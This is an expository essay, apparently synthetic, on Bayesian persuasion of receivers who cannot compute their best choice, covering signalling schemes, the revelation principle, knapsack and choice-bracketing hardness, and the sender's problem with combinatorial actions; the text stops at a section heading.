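# Persuading receivers who cannot compute their best choice

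## Persuasion, best responses and hard choices

In economics and computer science, persuasion means changing what somebody does by controlling what they know. The sender holds information and decides how much of it to reveal. The receiver sees the sender's message, revises her beliefs and chooses an action that affects them both. A drug company deciding which trials to run and a stockbroker with private forecasts are both senders.

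In the standard theory, the receiver updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and then takes the best action available to her. Finding that action is trivial when there are only two or three, but not when an action has many parts. A shopper on a budget may know precisely what each item is worth to her and still fail to find the best basket, because the number of possible baskets doubles with each additional item. Receivers in this position use shortcuts, and a sender who knows the shortcut can design his message with it in mind. Anyone, human or AI model, who has to accept, rank or select the outputs of an AI system is also a receiver and faces the same problem.

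### The persuasion game

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the game on which most later work builds. It runs in a fixed order.

1. Sender and receiver start from the same prior, a probability for each possible state of the world.
2. The sender announces a signalling scheme: a rule for which message he will send in each state, possibly at random.
3. The state comes about, and the scheme produces a message.
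4. The receiver, who knows the scheme, uses Bayes' rule to work out her posterior belief, meaning her probabilities over states given the message.
5. She takes an action, and both parties collect payoffs that depend on the action and the state.

A best response is an action that maximizes the receiver's expected payoff under her posterior. By convention, she breaks ties in the sender's favor.

Dughmi stresses in his 2017 survey, *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, that a rational receiver interprets a message only by how the scheme uses it. For example, an adviser who writes "excellent" in every reference letter gives employers no information. The game's strong assumption is that the sender sticks to the scheme he announced. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where rules bind the sender, such as medical journals that refuse to publish a trial unless the researchers registered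 it before enrolling patients. They also prove that a sender who cannot bind himself never gains more than one who can, so even when the assumption fails, the game gives an upper bound on the sender's gain.

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, illustrate the game with the sale of an apple. The buyer thinks the apple is good with probability 1/3 and bad with probability 2/3. Her payoff is 1 for buying a good apple, −1 for buying a bad one, and 0 for walking away. Without more information, her expected payoff from buying is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so she walks away. If the seller always reveals the quality, she buys only good apples, and he makes a sale with probability 1/3.

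He can do better by announcing that he will say "probably good" of every good apple and of a random 49.9% of the bad ones, and "definitely bad" of the rest. The chance that the apple is good and the buyer hears "probably good" is 1/3, or about 0.3333. The chance that it is bad and she hears the same words is 2/3 × 0.499, or about 0.3327. So once she hears them, the apple is good with probability just over one half, and she buys because her expected payoff is about 0.001. The chance of a sale is now 0.3333 + 0.3327, almost 2/3.

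Nobody has deceived the buyer, and her belief is correct, but she gains almost nothing from it. Her payoff averaged over all apples is about 0.0007, compared with 1/3 under full disclosure, so the seller keeps nearly all the value of his information. However, his scheme is sensitive to her prior. Yang and Zhang note that she would never have bought under it if her prior had been 0.32 instead of 1/3.

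Kamenica and Gentzkow's original example has the same structure. A court initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and a prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The court convicts 60% of the time, even though it knows that 70% of defendants are innocent.

### Why a message can stand for a recommended action

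The apple seller's two messages amount to "buy" and "don't buy", and messages in general can be treated as recommended actions. Suppose the receiver takes the same action after two different messages, and the sender merges those messages into one. The receiver's belief after the merged message is a weighted average of her two old beliefs. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so the action's payoff advantage over any other is also a weighted average of its two old values. Since both were at least zero, the average is too, and she still takes the action. Repeating the merging leaves one message per action.

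Kamenica and Gentzkow prove on this basis that the sender loses nothing by restricting himself to recommendations that the receiver always follows. Later authors call this the revelation principle, after a similar result about auctions and contracts. A recommendation is persuasive, in Dughmi's vocabulary, if the action is a best response at the belief which the recommendation itself creates. In symbols, recommending action *a* is persuasive if, for every alternative *b*,

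Σ μ(θ) · φ(θ, a) · [r(θ, a) − r(θ, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states θ, μ(θ) is the prior, φ(θ, a) is the probability of recommending *a* in state θ, and r is the receiver's payoff. For the apple, let q be the share of bad apples that the seller recommends. The condition becomes 1/3 − (2/3)q ≥ 0, so q can be at most one half, which is where the 49.9% comes from.

All this assumes that the receiver can tell whether the recommendation is best. The seller is held to one half because the buyer does the arithmetic. If she followed every recommendation unchecked, he would recommend every apple and she would lose 1/3 on average. Dughmi and Xu (2016) note in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a court that knows the prosecutor always claims guilt will ignore the claim and acquit. The apple buyer has only one alternative to rule out, but when the action is a bundle picked from n items,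 the recommended bundle may have to beat as many as 2ⁿ − 1 others.

The merging argument also requires a receiver who responds to averages in the right way, and many plausible receivers don't. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, considers one who ranks actions by how they do in the worst outcomes. Two messages may each lead her to the same action while their merger leads her to a different one. Yang and Zhang find a similar failure when the receiver may take any approximate best response, meaning any action whose expected payoff is less than a stated margin below the best. Their sender plans for the worst of these actions. In their example, the sender and receiver both want the action to match the state. Two states are common, each with its own matching action, and in a third, very rare state both actions are worthless. The margin is so wide that the receiver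 is sure to choose the matching action only when she is certain of the state. With three messages, the sender can reveal the state, and she matches it almost every time. With two messages, one per action, the rare state has to share a message with a common one. That message leaves her uncertain, so she may choose the wrong action, and the sender can count on at most half the payoff he got with three messages.

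A receiver who chooses by rule of thumb isn't guaranteed to respond well to averages either, so results about persuading her can't simply rely on the revelation principle.

### Three computations, each of which can be hard

Computer scientists usually judge how hard a computation is by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. A method counts as fast if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time), which rules out methods whose steps double with each extra item. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" answer can be confirmed quickly given the right piece of evidence, called a certificate. Some of these questions have no known fast method. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a fast method for it would give fast methods for all of NP. Whether a fast method exists for every problem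 in NP is the P versus NP question. It remains open, but computer scientists widely believe the answer is no, according to Wojtowicz (2024) in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*.

In a persuasion game somebody has to compute at three points.

The sender designs the scheme by solving a linear program, since the persuasiveness conditions are linear inequalities. Fast general methods exist for linear programs, but the size of this one depends on the number of states. In Dughmi and Xu's model, a state is a list of payoffs, one per action, and the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of actions. They find a fast exact method when the actions' payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. When the draws come from different distributions, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the certificates for any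 question in NP. The receiver's problem in their model is easy, because she compares n expected payoffs and takes the largest. If she picks a combination instead, the sender may be unable even to approximate his optimum quickly, as *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) proves for several kinds of combination.

Wojtowicz studies another problem for the sender, who has a set of true facts and wants to find a subset that raises the receiver's belief in a claim above a threshold. Each added fact can change how the others bear on the claim, and finding a subset that works is NP-hard.

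Receivers can find it hard to turn a message into a belief. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a receiver who knows how messages are produced but has no table of their probabilities, like an investor who understands the accounting and auditing procedures behind a company's disclosure. Liu models the procedure as a circuit that takes in the state and some random bits and outputs a message. Even with a small, fixed set of states, actions and payoffs, no fast method finds the best action for every circuit and message unless one action is best in every state. This result relies on an assumption that would follow from P ≠ NP, and it holds even with only two possible messages. The circuit can place the posterior so near a point of indifference that choosing the better action requires deciding whether most assignments of true and false satisfy an arbitrary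 logical formula. These are worst cases, as Liu says, and many real disclosures will have structure that makes them readable. Updating is also NP-hard for people who learn by watching one another's actions in a network, according to *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017).

Finally, the receiver has to choose. Even if she is given the correct posterior and the expected value of every item on offer, she still has to find the best combination. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model formally allows for this problem because its set of actions is very general. They have the receiver take the maximum and remark that she "solves a simple decision problem". They mean that she doesn't have to guess the sender's strategy, which is true, but finding the maximum can still take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, count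 1,024 possible bundles from just ten goods, and a careful buyer would have to check each one against her budget.

An economist might reply that people don't have to compare all the bundles, only behave *as if* they had. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a false defence, because someone whose choices match the solutions of an intractable problem has solved it, by whatever route, so it was not intractable after all. Their argument seems right for a receiver who is supposed to choose well whatever she faces. It has less force when the problem is small or she is lucky, since habit or a good guess may lead her to the best bundle.

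### The knapsack problem and the greedy rule

The standard example of such a choice is the knapsack problem. Each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the set of items with the greatest total value whose total weight stays within a limit. Choosing what to buy on a budget has the same form, with prices in place of weights. Such a choice is called a combinatorial action, meaning one made of many parts.

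Take a limit of 10 kg and three items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 kg | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 kg | 6 | 1.2 |

There are eight bundles, counting the empty one. A with B and A with C each weigh 11 kg, which rules both out. B with C weighs exactly 10 kg and is worth 13, the most of any allowed bundle.

A person in a hurry would probably start with the item that looks best and keep adding items while they fit, rather than list all eight bundles. This is the greedy rule, and it can take items in order of value or of value per unit of weight. Here both versions take A first, after which nothing else fits, so the receiver gets 9 when she could have had 13. The greedy rule is a heuristic, a fast rule that may not find the best response, and a sender can exploit its predictability.

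The sender influences the receiver's choice by changing the items' expected values, which are calculated from her posterior belief. A message that changes her belief about one item can change which bundle is best. If good news raised the expected value of A from 9 to 14, A alone would be worth more than B and C together.

A greedy rule that goes only by value per kilo can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the limit is 100 kg and there are two items, one of 1 kg worth 2 and one of 100 kg worth 100. The rule takes the small item, which has the better ratio, and then has no room for the large one. A repaired rule loads items in order of value per kilo until one does not fit, then compares the loaded bundle with that item alone and keeps whichever is worth more. The bundle and that item together exceed the weight limit and have the best ratios, so their combined value is at least that of the best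 bundle that fits. One of the two must therefore be worth at least half as much as the best bundle (provided every item fits by itself). A proof that a method always obtains at least a stated fraction of the best payoff is called an approximation guarantee.

The knapsack problem is one of the easier NP-hard problems. Fast methods get within any chosen percentage of the best value, and if the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can solve large cases exactly by filling in a table of the best value for each weight limit. Some other combinatorial problems cannot be approximated this well unless P = NP. Difficulty also varies from case to case. Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, ask whether any bundle within the weight limit reaches a target value, such as $218 in one example. At a target of $20 almost any bundle would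 do, and at $300 probably none would. The hard cases lie in between, around the target that a random instance has an even chance of reaching.

An approximation guarantee limits how much value the receiver loses, but it does not determine which bundle she chooses. Two bundles within one per cent of each other in value to her may have no item in common, and the sender may care a great deal which one she takes.

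### Checking a recommendation

Could the receiver skip the search, let the sender recommend a bundle, and check it? That depends on what she wants to check.

Suppose the sender recommends B and C and says they are worth 13. The receiver can confirm this by adding two weights and two values. Checking a recommended bundle takes hardly any longer with forty items, and the bundle itself proves that some bundle reaches 13. It is harder to check that *no* bundle exceeds 13. No single bundle proves this, and even after a dozen failed attempts to do better, the next might succeed. With three items the receiver can go through all eight bundles, but with forty there are about a trillion. In Franco and colleagues' terms, checking a "yes" is fast, while checking a "no" is intractable if coNP ≠ NP, a standard conjecture related to P ≠ NP.

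A persuasive recommendation involves a claim of the second kind, that nothing else is better at the receiver's posterior. So a receiver who cannot find the best bundle cannot, in general, confirm that the recommended bundle is the best one. Even people who find the best bundle may not know that they have. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) reports an experiment in which only a minority of participants reached the best bundle, and those who did "appeared not to realise" that they had.

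The receiver can always compare the recommended bundle with the best one she found herself and take the better of the two, so she never ends up worse off than she would on her own. But she can't tell whether a bundle better than hers is the best one available, so the sender can recommend whichever of the better bundles suits him.

Wojtowicz finds that persuasive messages are hard to discover but easy to check. His receiver checks only whether the reported facts raise her belief above the threshold, and the selected facts serve as a certificate for a "yes" answer. She does not check whether the omitted facts would have lowered her belief again. The asymmetry therefore concerns beliefs and the sender's search, and does not show that a receiver can easily check that an action is best.

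### Long lists

Large menus and hard combinations can both stop receivers from optimising, but they are different obstacles. Bossaerts and colleagues mention that a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products. A shopper who wants the single best one can look at each product once, remember the best so far, and finish in one pass through the list. That is tedious and nobody does it, but it isn't intractable in the technical sense, because doubling the list only doubles the work. In a knapsack problem, adding one item doubles the number of bundles. The shopper may already know the value of every item and still have difficulty working out which bundle is best.

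The two cases differ in whether the options are written out explicitly. A knapsack problem with forty items can be stated with forty weights, forty values and a limit, but it has about a trillion options. Chen finds that the same distinction matters in the sender's problem. A linear program of manageable size finds the best scheme when the linear pieces that describe the receiver's attitude to risk are listed explicitly, but the exact problem is NP-hard, even with two actions, when a compact rule generates those pieces.

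The difference affects what a sceptical receiver can do about a recommendation. She can spot-check a flat list: if a tenth of the products were better than the recommended one, fifty random looks would miss all of them only about one time in 200. Drawing random bundles helps her much less, because a bundle in the top thousandth of a trillion may still have up to a billion better ones, whereas a product in the top thousandth of 40,000 has at most forty, few enough to look for. The remedy for a flat list is easier inspection, through more time, better labels or a trustworthy search tool, but better labels don't help a shopper who is choosing a bundle and already knows every weight and value.

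## Theory of how a receiver chooses when optimising is out of reach

A proof that a receiver can't always find her best response doesn't show what she does instead. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) narrows the possibilities by asking which patterns of choice a fast algorithm could produce. The paper is also the first chapter of Camara's dissertation, *Complexity in Economic Theory* (2022). Its model covers only the receiver's choice, with known odds and no sender.

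### Choices that a fast algorithm can make

Camara's receiver makes n decisions at once and cares about the whole list of results, X = (X₁, …, Xₙ). Each Xᵢ is a lottery, meaning a payoff that depends on a state of the world she doesn't know. Xᵢ might be an investor's income from asset i or the quantity of good i that a shopper gets.

Most of the results concern product menus, where the receiver picks one option for each decision and no pick restricts the others. Unlike a knapsack problem, a product menu has no budget or weight limit, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

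Camara calls her choices tractable if a single algorithm produces them on every menu in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. This requirement is lenient, since an algorithm whose running time grows with the hundredth power of that length would meet it, though nobody could use it. Tractability restricts how choices vary across all menus but doesn't limit any single choice, because an algorithm can store the best answer to one menu.

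A receiver's choices are rational, in Camara's sense, if they maximize the expected value of *some* continuous utility function on every menu. That function need not be the payoff she cares about.

### Choice bracketing

Choice bracketing means splitting one large decision into smaller ones and making each with little or no regard to the others. Bracketing is narrow when the receiver makes every smaller decision without considering the others at all.

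Suppose the receiver's choices are tractable, rational and symmetric, where symmetric means she doesn't mind which part a given payoff comes from. Camara proves that if P ≠ NP, an observer could not tell her choices from narrow bracketing. Her utility has to be additive across the parts:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

This restriction is severe for an investor who cares only about total income, and so has utility f(x₁ + x₂ + …) for some function f. Under additivity, what a dollar from one asset adds to her utility can't depend on how much the other assets paid. But all the dollars go into the same total, so each extra dollar must add the same amount however much she already has. Then f is a straight line and she is risk-neutral, caring only about her average income. With f(z) = √z, a common way to represent risk aversion, the first dollar adds 1 and the second only 0.41, which breaks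 additivity. So if an investor cares only about total income, dislikes risk and makes tractable choices, she must sometimes fail to maximize expected utility.

The receiver could be cautious about each asset separately, with utility √x₁ + √x₂ + …, and remain additive. But a dollar from each of two assets would then give her a utility of 2, while two dollars from one asset would give her only 1.41, although the total amount of money is the same.

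The proof is easiest to follow when only the largest part counts. Camara's example is a person who likes all fruits equally but can eat only one before the rest spoil. A single coin toss decides which fruits she gets, and for each fruit she chooses whether to receive it on heads or on tails. With two fruits, she should choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees her a fruit. A narrow bracketer considers each fruit separately, so heads and tails seem equally good. She may choose heads for both, which leaves her a half chance of getting no fruit.

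We can replace the coin with many equally likely states, each standing for a condition such as "v₁ is true or v₂ is false". For each variable, she chooses between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery, and each lottery pays 1 in exactly those states whose condition that setting of the variable satisfies. Her expected utility is then the share of conditions she satisfies. If she could always maximize it quickly, she could also quickly satisfy as many such conditions as possible, which is NP-hard. Camara extends the construction to every symmetric utility function that isn't additive.

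The difficulty here comes from uncertainty. If the receiver knew the state, and more of each part was never worse for her, she could choose optimally from a product menu by taking the highest payoff in each part. A sender who reveals everything therefore makes her choice easy, but one who reveals only part of what he knows may leave her with a correct belief and an intractable decision.

Shoppers rarely have symmetric preferences, since a winter coat can't stand in for sunscreen. Camara finds that without symmetry, tractable and rational choices look like *dynamic* choice bracketing, in which the receiver may link some decisions as long as she doesn't have to consider too many together. Suppose a consumer is deciding where to live and how much sunscreen and how many coats to buy. Sunscreen and coats don't affect each other directly, but both depend on location. If shops had no sunscreen,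 she might move somewhere colder and need a coat, so she can't make the three decisions separately. She can, however, work out how much sunscreen and how many coats would be best for each possible location, and then compare the locations on that basis. With ten locations and twenty such goods, each offering ten options, this takes about 2,000 evaluations, compared with 10²¹ for going through every combination.

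Camara's condition for when this works is called Hadwiger separability. It uses a drawing with a dot for each part of the decision. A line joins two dots if her utility can't be split into one term that ignores the first part and another that ignores the second. In the example, the only lines join location to each good. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest set of dots, all joined to one another, that you can get by deleting dots or merging joined dots into one. Utility is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of parts. In the example, it doesn't grow as she adds goods, provided they interact only through location. If every good affected every other, it would equal the number of goods. Symmetric preferences allow only two drawings, one with every line and one with none, which is why symmetry leads back to additive utility.

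The claim that tractable and rational choices *must* have this form needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, even for an algorithm that gets a moderately short hint depending only on the length of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-term clauses. The converse needs no conjecture, because Camara constructs a dynamic bracketing algorithm that, with such a hint, maximizes any Hadwiger separable utility on product menus in polynomial time.

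A shared budget makes choosing harder, because money spent on one part is no longer available for another. *The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2021) suggests that households cope by budgeting from the top down. They divide income between saving and consumption, then consumption into food, transport, entertainment and so on, until each remaining decision is small. Rules of thumb, such as spending about 30% on housing, help at the upper levels but hardly exist for individual products. The same purchase can also fall under different headings, so somebody may buy an item as a birthday gift but refuse it as an ordinary expense. A receiver who budgets this way responds to labels, even when they carry no information about the item.

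### The trilemma

Bracketing is harmless if the receiver's true payoff is separable. If it isn't, according to Camara, she may lose almost everything by choosing consistently.

This example applies Camara's construction to an investor whose true payoff is the square root of her total income. She has 100 assets, and there are 102 equally likely states. For each asset she chooses between a "solo" version, which pays 1 only in that asset's own state, and a "shared" version, which pays 1 in states 101 and 102. On its own, the shared version of any asset looks twice as good because it pays twice as often. An investor with additive utility who likes money therefore chooses the shared version for all 100 assets. Her payoff is √100 = 10 with probability 2/102, or 0.196 on average. The best plan is to choose one shared version and 99 solo ones, which pays 1 in 101 of the 102 states, or 0.990 on average.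 She therefore gets about a fifth of the best average payoff, and with 10,000 assets she would get about 2%.

Dynamic bracketing doesn't save her. Among n parts, a Hadwiger separable utility always has a set of roughly n/log n that don't interact with one another, and the same trap works on those. Camara concludes that for many objectives, including this one, no rule has all three of these properties:

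- it is tractable;
- it is consistent with the expected utility axioms, which means rational in the sense above;
- it guarantees some fixed positive fraction of the best payoff, however many decisions there are.

This result assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, even with a short hint. The conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP and weaker than the exponential time hypothesis.

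Any two of the properties are compatible. Exact maximization is consistent and gets the full payoff but is intractable, while bracketing is tractable and consistent but can get almost nothing. A receiver who gives up consistency can have a tractable rule with a decent guarantee, such as a version of the greedy rule without a weight limit. She settles the parts in a fixed order, choosing each given her earlier choices and as if all later parts will pay zero. In the example, she takes the shared version of the first asset. A second shared version would raise her payoff from 1 to 1.41 in the same two states, a gain of 0.83/102, while a solo version gains 1/102. She therefore takes the solo version of every remaining asset and so reaches the best plan. The rule doesn't always find the best plan, but Camara proves that it guarantees at least half the best payoff whenever more income never hurts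 and has diminishing returns.

Such a receiver looks irrational to an observer. She gives early decisions absolute priority over later ones, which no continuous utility function can reproduce, and she may reach a different result if the same decisions come in a different order. She can do better by working out both the greedy plan and the bracketed plan and keeping whichever is worth more, which is never worse than bracketing alone. But she then looks even less rational, because her apparent preferences change with the menu. She can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which somebody who picks A over B when both are available shouldn't pick B over A from another menu. When only the largest part counts, Camara also finds a randomized rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best payoff, and somebody who uses it may choose differently each time she sees the same menu.

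So erratic choices, or choices that depend on the order of the questions, are not good evidence that a receiver is careless or doesn't know what she wants, and consistent choices don't show that she is doing well by her own standards. The theorem doesn't predict which rule she will use, which a sender would need to know to exploit her shortcut. Camara acknowledges this limit in a later letter, *Tractable Choice* (2023), which separates what people can do from what they will do when a problem is intractable.

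### Shortcuts for long lists

Three older ideas about choice come closer to naming a rule, and all three suit long flat lists.

Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means setting a standard and stopping at the first option that meets it. The receiver's choice depends on the order of the list and on where she sets the standard. If the fourth hotel on a page is good enough, she never sees the fifth, even if it is better and cheaper. Satisficing can still count as rational in Camara's sense. For example, if her utility function is flat above the standard, she is indifferent among all acceptable options, and the order of the list only breaks the tie.

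In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the receiver picks an attribute, such as price, discards every option that fails her cutoff, and repeats this with other attributes until one option is left. Her choice depends on which attributes she can see and which come to mind first. She can discard an excellent option that narrowly misses an early cutoff, because its strengths on other attributes don't compensate. *On the Computational Complexity of Consumer Decision Rules* (2004) considers a new bookstore with more than 250,000 titles and finds that the efficiency of a decision rule depends on how the shopper looks up information. Using a catalogue with filters is much quicker than checking books one at a time, but whoever designs the filters chooses the attributes.

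A consideration set is the short list of options that a receiver compares. She may choose the best option in the set but miss a better one that she never considered. Whether she considers an option depends on its prominence and placement, or just on whether anyone mentioned it.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of John, who spends a little over $3 every morning on a coffee and a newspaper, dislikes public transport, and believes he can't afford a car. Mary tells him that she has financed one at $99 a month. He already knew about such loans and says he has no spare $99. She points out that he could give up the coffee and the paper, and he buys the car. Mary has pointed to a bundle that he could have afforded all along, without telling him any new fact about cars, loans or his own tastes.

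A recommendation can change what a receiver with a limited consideration set does without changing her beliefs about the world. In the standard persuasion game, a message works only by changing beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues expect the effect to come all at once, because one example is enough to bring an idea to mind. If people instead copied one another because they were unsure of a product's quality or wanted to conform, each further adopter would add to the effect.

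These rules help less when a receiver has to build a bundle. A consideration set still helps, since comparing five ready-made bundles is easy. Satisficing may not help. *The Complexity of Choice and Loss Aversion* (Tshuva, 2018) shows that finding a good-enough bundle is itself NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard). A low standard is easy to meet in practice, but meeting a high one can be as hard as finding the best bundle.

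### The worst-case objection

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They may not matter for ordinary decisions, such as what to buy in a supermarket, because those decisions aren't designed to encode a logic puzzle.

Camara replies in a letter that the problem is the definition of rationality. Suppose an algorithm solves 99% of cases in a minute and takes a year over the other 1%. A sensible person runs it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, picks something reasonable. Her behavior is tractable, since she always decides in about a minute, but it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. Anyone who thinks she is behaving well should therefore relax the definition of rationality and keep the definition of tractability. Camara also answers the objection that people aren't Turing machines, the idealized computers of complexity theory. The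 theorems assume only that people can't quickly solve problems that seem to have no fast algorithm. If someone could, her choices would themselves be a way to solve those problems.

This seems right as a defence of the theorems, but it concedes most of the sceptic's point. If the receiver does well 99% of the time, the theory has little to add about her ordinary decisions. For persuasion, it matters more who determines whether her problem is among the other 1%. Camara describes a holding company that offers an investor a share in its subsidiaries. The company could list what each subsidiary earns in each event, or it could announce that profits will be high if a delivery route below a certain length exists. With the second description, the investor would have to solve a notoriously hard routing problem to value the offer. Camara's theorems don't rely on such tricks, because they assume plain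 descriptions. The difficulty in this example also lies in valuing the offer, before any choice among combinations. Still, good average performance on naturally occurring problems is less reassuring when an interested party writes the problem.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that ordinary shopping can be computationally hard too. Their consumer wants a set of devices that together handle calls, texts, e-mail, music, the internet and photos. Each product has a price and some of these features. Deciding whether she can get all the features within her budget is NP-complete, even though her tastes are very simple. They add that a large number of possible bundles does not by itself make the problem hard, since some problems with exponentially many candidates can be solved quickly.

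The result depends on how the consumer represents her preferences. If she had a table with the utility of every bundle, she could look up the best one, but the table would be too long for anybody to hold in mind. A stronger objection is that she has only one utility function, which may be an easy one, and evolution may have equipped her to maximize it. Gilboa and colleagues answer that new products keep changing the problem, which is plausible for electronics but less so for somebody buying the same groceries every week. They also contrast a graduate student on $25,000 a year, who can afford few bundles and compare them consciously, with the same person on a professor's salary. The contrast is intuitive, but it relies on the number of bundles, which by their own account isn't enough to show that a problem is hard.

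Echenique, Golovin and Wierman pose the most direct challenge in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010). They prove that records of what a consumer bought at various prices and incomes can never show her doing something intractable. If some utility function explains her purchases, then one that is easy to maximize also explains them. In *Complexity and economics* (2011), they add that this function is easy to maximize in every budget set. A consumer can therefore behave as if she maximizes some utility function without doing anything intractable, even though maximizing a given utility function may be intractable.

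This is the best version of the "as if" defence of standard theory. It doesn't contradict Camara, because Echenique and colleagues need to match only a finite set of past purchases, without risk, while Camara requires one rule to cover every menu of lotteries. Their theorem is also about what an outsider can infer. The easy utility function that fits the data may not be the one the consumer cares about, and her losses have to be measured by the one she cares about. An analyst or sender who sees only consistent purchases can't tell whether she is getting the best bundle or following a convenient rule that leaves her much worse off.

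The objection does succeed against one use of the theory, which is to explain every shortcut people take by intractability. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people faced two choices, each between two gambles, and considered them separately even though there were only four combinations to compare. Something other than exponential growth in the number of combinations made comparing them hard, or not worth the trouble. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a measure of difficulty that applies to choices this small. Two options are easy to compare when they are similar feature by feature, or when one is nearly better in every respect, and hard to compare when each has large advantages over the other. A receiver can therefore struggle to choose between just two options, and a sender can affect how hard she finds the comparison by choosing which alternative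 to place beside his favorite.

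## Theory of the sender's problem when the receiver chooses a combination

Camara's theorems concern a receiver who chooses from a menu with no sender involved. A sender who wants to influence her has a computation of his own, which grows with the number of actions open to her. Her action might be a path through a network or a division of resources among projects, with far too many possibilities to list. In his survey, Dughmi raised the open question of when the sender can still find a good signalling scheme in time that depends on the size of her optimization problem rather than the number of its solutions. He had in mind a receiver who solves a linear or convex program, which she can usually do quickly, so he was assuming that her own choice is manageable.

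### Choosing a feasible set

In *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, Kaito Fujii and Shinsaku Sakaue answer the question for several kinds of combination. Their model has n elements, such as stocks or roads, and a rule for which sets of them are feasible. The receiver picks one feasible set. In each state, every element has one payoff for the receiver and another for the sender. In the hardness results, a set's payoff is the sum of its elements' payoffs.

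| Constraint | Example | How the receiver finds her best response |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform matroid: at most k elements | An investor picks k stocks | Take the k with the highest expected payoffs |
| Partition matroid: a limited number from each group | An organiser picks one committee member per group | Take the best in each group |
| Graphic matroid: links that form no closed loop | A company builds a grid that reaches every consumer | Add links from best to worst, skipping any that close a loop |
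| Path: a route from start to destination | A taxi driver picks a route | Run a standard shortest-path algorithm |

A matroid is a family of feasible sets with two properties. Every subset of a feasible set is feasible, and if one feasible set has more elements than another, the smaller set can gain some element it lacks from the larger one and stay feasible. These properties guarantee that the greedy rule finds the best set. A weight limit can break the second property. In the earlier knapsack with a 10 kg limit, B and C together are feasible and so is A alone, but neither B nor C fits with A.

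### The sender's linear program

By the revelation principle, the sender can restrict himself to recommending feasible sets. Let φ(θ, S) be the probability that he recommends S in state θ, and let s and r be the payoffs of the sender and the receiver. He solves:

maximize Σθ μ(θ) ΣS φ(θ, S) · s(θ, S)

subject to

Σθ μ(θ) · φ(θ, S) · [r(θ, S) − r(θ, S′)] ≥ 0 for all feasible S and S′,

ΣS φ(θ, S) = 1 and φ(θ, S) ≥ 0 for every state θ.

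The objective is the sender's expected payoff. It averages his payoff over the sets he recommends in each state, then averages across states using the prior. The inequality is the earlier persuasiveness condition, with feasible sets as the actions. The last line requires the recommendation probabilities in each state to be nonnegative and sum to one.

This program is hard only because of its size. An investor who picks 10 of 40 stocks has about 848 million possible portfolios, so the program has about 848 million variables for each state and about 7 × 10¹⁷ persuasiveness inequalities.

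### Why no shortcut works in general

A long program can have a short solution, so its length alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Fujii and Sakaue prove that approximating the sender's optimum within any constant factor is NP-hard for all four constraints in the table. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee the sender even 1% of the best scheme's payoff.

The partition result relies on the fact that one receiver who picks an element from each of n pairs behaves just like n separate people who hear the same public announcement and each make one yes-or-no choice. Dughmi and Xu had shown in 2017 that the sender's problem is hard to approximate in the setting with n people.

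For the investor, the proof starts from the NP-hard problem of telling whether some assignment of values satisfies nearly all the equations in a linear system or no assignment satisfies more than a small fraction. It turns the system into a persuasion problem with one state for each unknown and one extra state. The investor's posterior probabilities, after rescaling, can represent the values of the unknowns.

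Each equation gets three stocks. Take the equation x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the first two states. The plain stock is worth 1 in every state. The other two have expected values of 1 + (0.5 − p₁ − p₂) and 1 − (0.5 − p₁ − p₂). If the belief satisfies the equation, all three have an expected value of 1. If it doesn't, one of the other two has a higher expected value than the plain stock. For example, if p₁ and p₂ are both 0.3, the expected values are 1, 0.9 and 1.1.

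The investor may hold as many stocks as there are equations, and the adviser earns commission only on plain stocks. The investor first takes the stock worth more than 1 from each violated equation. She fills the remaining slots, one for each satisfied equation, with stocks worth exactly 1, and chooses plain ones because she breaks ties in the adviser's favor. The adviser's commission at any belief is therefore proportional to the number of equations that the belief satisfies, so a message that earns him a high commission contains a near-solution to the system.

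These hard cases need many states and a receiver who is exactly indifferent at the right beliefs, and such exact ties are fragile. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, finds that for yes-or-no choices the sender can get close to his optimum in polynomial time if the receiver will accept a small, fixed loss on each choice. Xu assumes that the sender's payoff is the same function of her choices in every state and that each additional "yes" helps him, at a diminishing rate.

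### When there are few states

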